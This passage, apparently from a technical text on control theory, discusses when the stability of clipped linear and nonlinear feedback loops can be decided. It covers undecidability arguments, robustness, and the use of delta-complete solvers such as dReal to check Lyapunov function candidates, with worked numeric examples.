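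- If $\mu > 0$, every run converges, and $x^2$ is a Lyapunov function. At $x = 1$ it falls by only about $0.2\mu$ per step, so the grid must be finer when $\mu$ is smaller.
- If $\mu = -0.01$, the loop has an attracting equilibrium near 1.05. The interval $[1, 1.2]$ maps into $[1.001, 1.178]$, so it traps runs with a margin of 0.001. The bound above guarantees that about 6,500 cells are enough to find it.
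- If $\mu = 0$, the state $x = 1$ is an equilibrium, so no Lyapunov function exists on the interval. But every other state between 0 and 1.5 moves towards the goal, so an inward push of any size frees the runs that would have stopped at 1. With a push of one billionth per step, getting past 1 takes about 160,000 steps, but the run does reach the goal. The failure has no margin, and both searches run for ever.

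The procedure fails in principle at only one value of $\mu$, but it is impractical at nearby values. For $\mu = -10^{-12}$, the guarantee would require about 65 trillion cells.

The failure search can also look for other kinds of evidence. Solving $g(x) = x$ by algebra finds the equilibrium at $\mu = 0$ immediately. For clipped linear loops, Blondel and colleagues describe a search, due to Alexander Megretski, that tries every cycle length in turn and halts if the loop has a cycle away from the goal. If every failing loop had such a cycle, running Megretski's search alongside Sontag's would decide stability, which no algorithm can do. So some clipped linear loops are not globally asymptotically stable and have no cycle away from the goal.

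The same argument applies to any evidence that a program can check, including proofs. If every failing loop had a proof of its failure from the standard axioms of mathematics, a program could list all proofs while Sontag's method ran, and one of the two would always halt. So if those axioms prove nothing false, some clipped linear loop fails even though no proof from them can show it.

The loops in Blondel and colleagues' construction are also fragile. A program that never halts keeps the flag at exactly 1, but if a push lowers the flag by a millionth and no later push restores it, the state reaches the goal after about twenty steps. Fragility also matters for reachability, the question of which states a run can get to. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) treats a system as robust if infinitesimal disturbances don't change the answer, and reachability is decidable for such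 systems. However, *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a result by Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin that, under another definition of robustness, major verification problems stay undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

### Solvers that work up to a tolerance

Exact algebra can settle conditions made of polynomials, but a pendulum's equations contain sines and many policies contain tanh units. For these, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, relax the question. The user supplies a formula and a tolerance $\delta > 0$, and the solver always returns one of two answers:

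- "Unsatisfiable" means that no state satisfies the formula.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that some state satisfies the formula after every inequality in it has been loosened by up to $\delta$.

dReal, the solver that verified some of the certificates in earlier sections, works this way. To check a candidate $V$, we ask it for a violating state, meaning a state in the region and outside the excluded ball where $V(g(x)) \ge V(x)$. "Unsatisfiable" then proves the decrease condition. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also writes out a proof of its answer that a separate program can check.

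A "δ-satisfiable" answer means only that the condition may be violated. It guarantees that some state satisfies $V(g(x)) \ge V(x) - \delta$, so $V$ may rise there or fall by at most $\delta$. For the loop $x^+ = 0.9x$ with $V = x^2$, $V$ falls by $0.19x^2$ at each step. With $\delta = 0.001$, that drop is less than the tolerance for every state within about 0.07 of the goal. If the excluded ball has radius 0.01, the solver may therefore report a possible violation even though $V$ is valid. With a radius of 0.08, it must return a proof. The tolerance should be below about 0.000019 to get a proof with a radius of 0.01.

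The first step after such an answer is to evaluate $V$ at the reported state and its successor in high precision. If $V$ doesn't decrease between them, the candidate is wrong. If it does, the answer is inconclusive, and the next step is to run the solver again with a smaller tolerance.

If the candidate is valid, shrinking the tolerance must eventually produce a proof. Suppose the solver kept answering "δ-satisfiable" as the tolerance shrank to zero. The corresponding states all lie in a bounded region, so some of them converge to a limit state. By continuity, $V$ doesn't fall at that limit state, so the candidate isn't valid. An engineer may never get an answer when there is again an exact balance, with $V$ staying level at some state and falling everywhere else.

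*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to formulas that ask whether some choice of coefficients works for all states, which is the form of a whole Lyapunov search. For these formulas, "unsatisfiable" proves that the family contains no Lyapunov function on that region. "δ-satisfiable" comes with coefficients that meet the conditions only up to the tolerance, so the resulting function is still a candidate. To prove that it works, the solver has to search for a state that violates the conditions and return "unsatisfiable".
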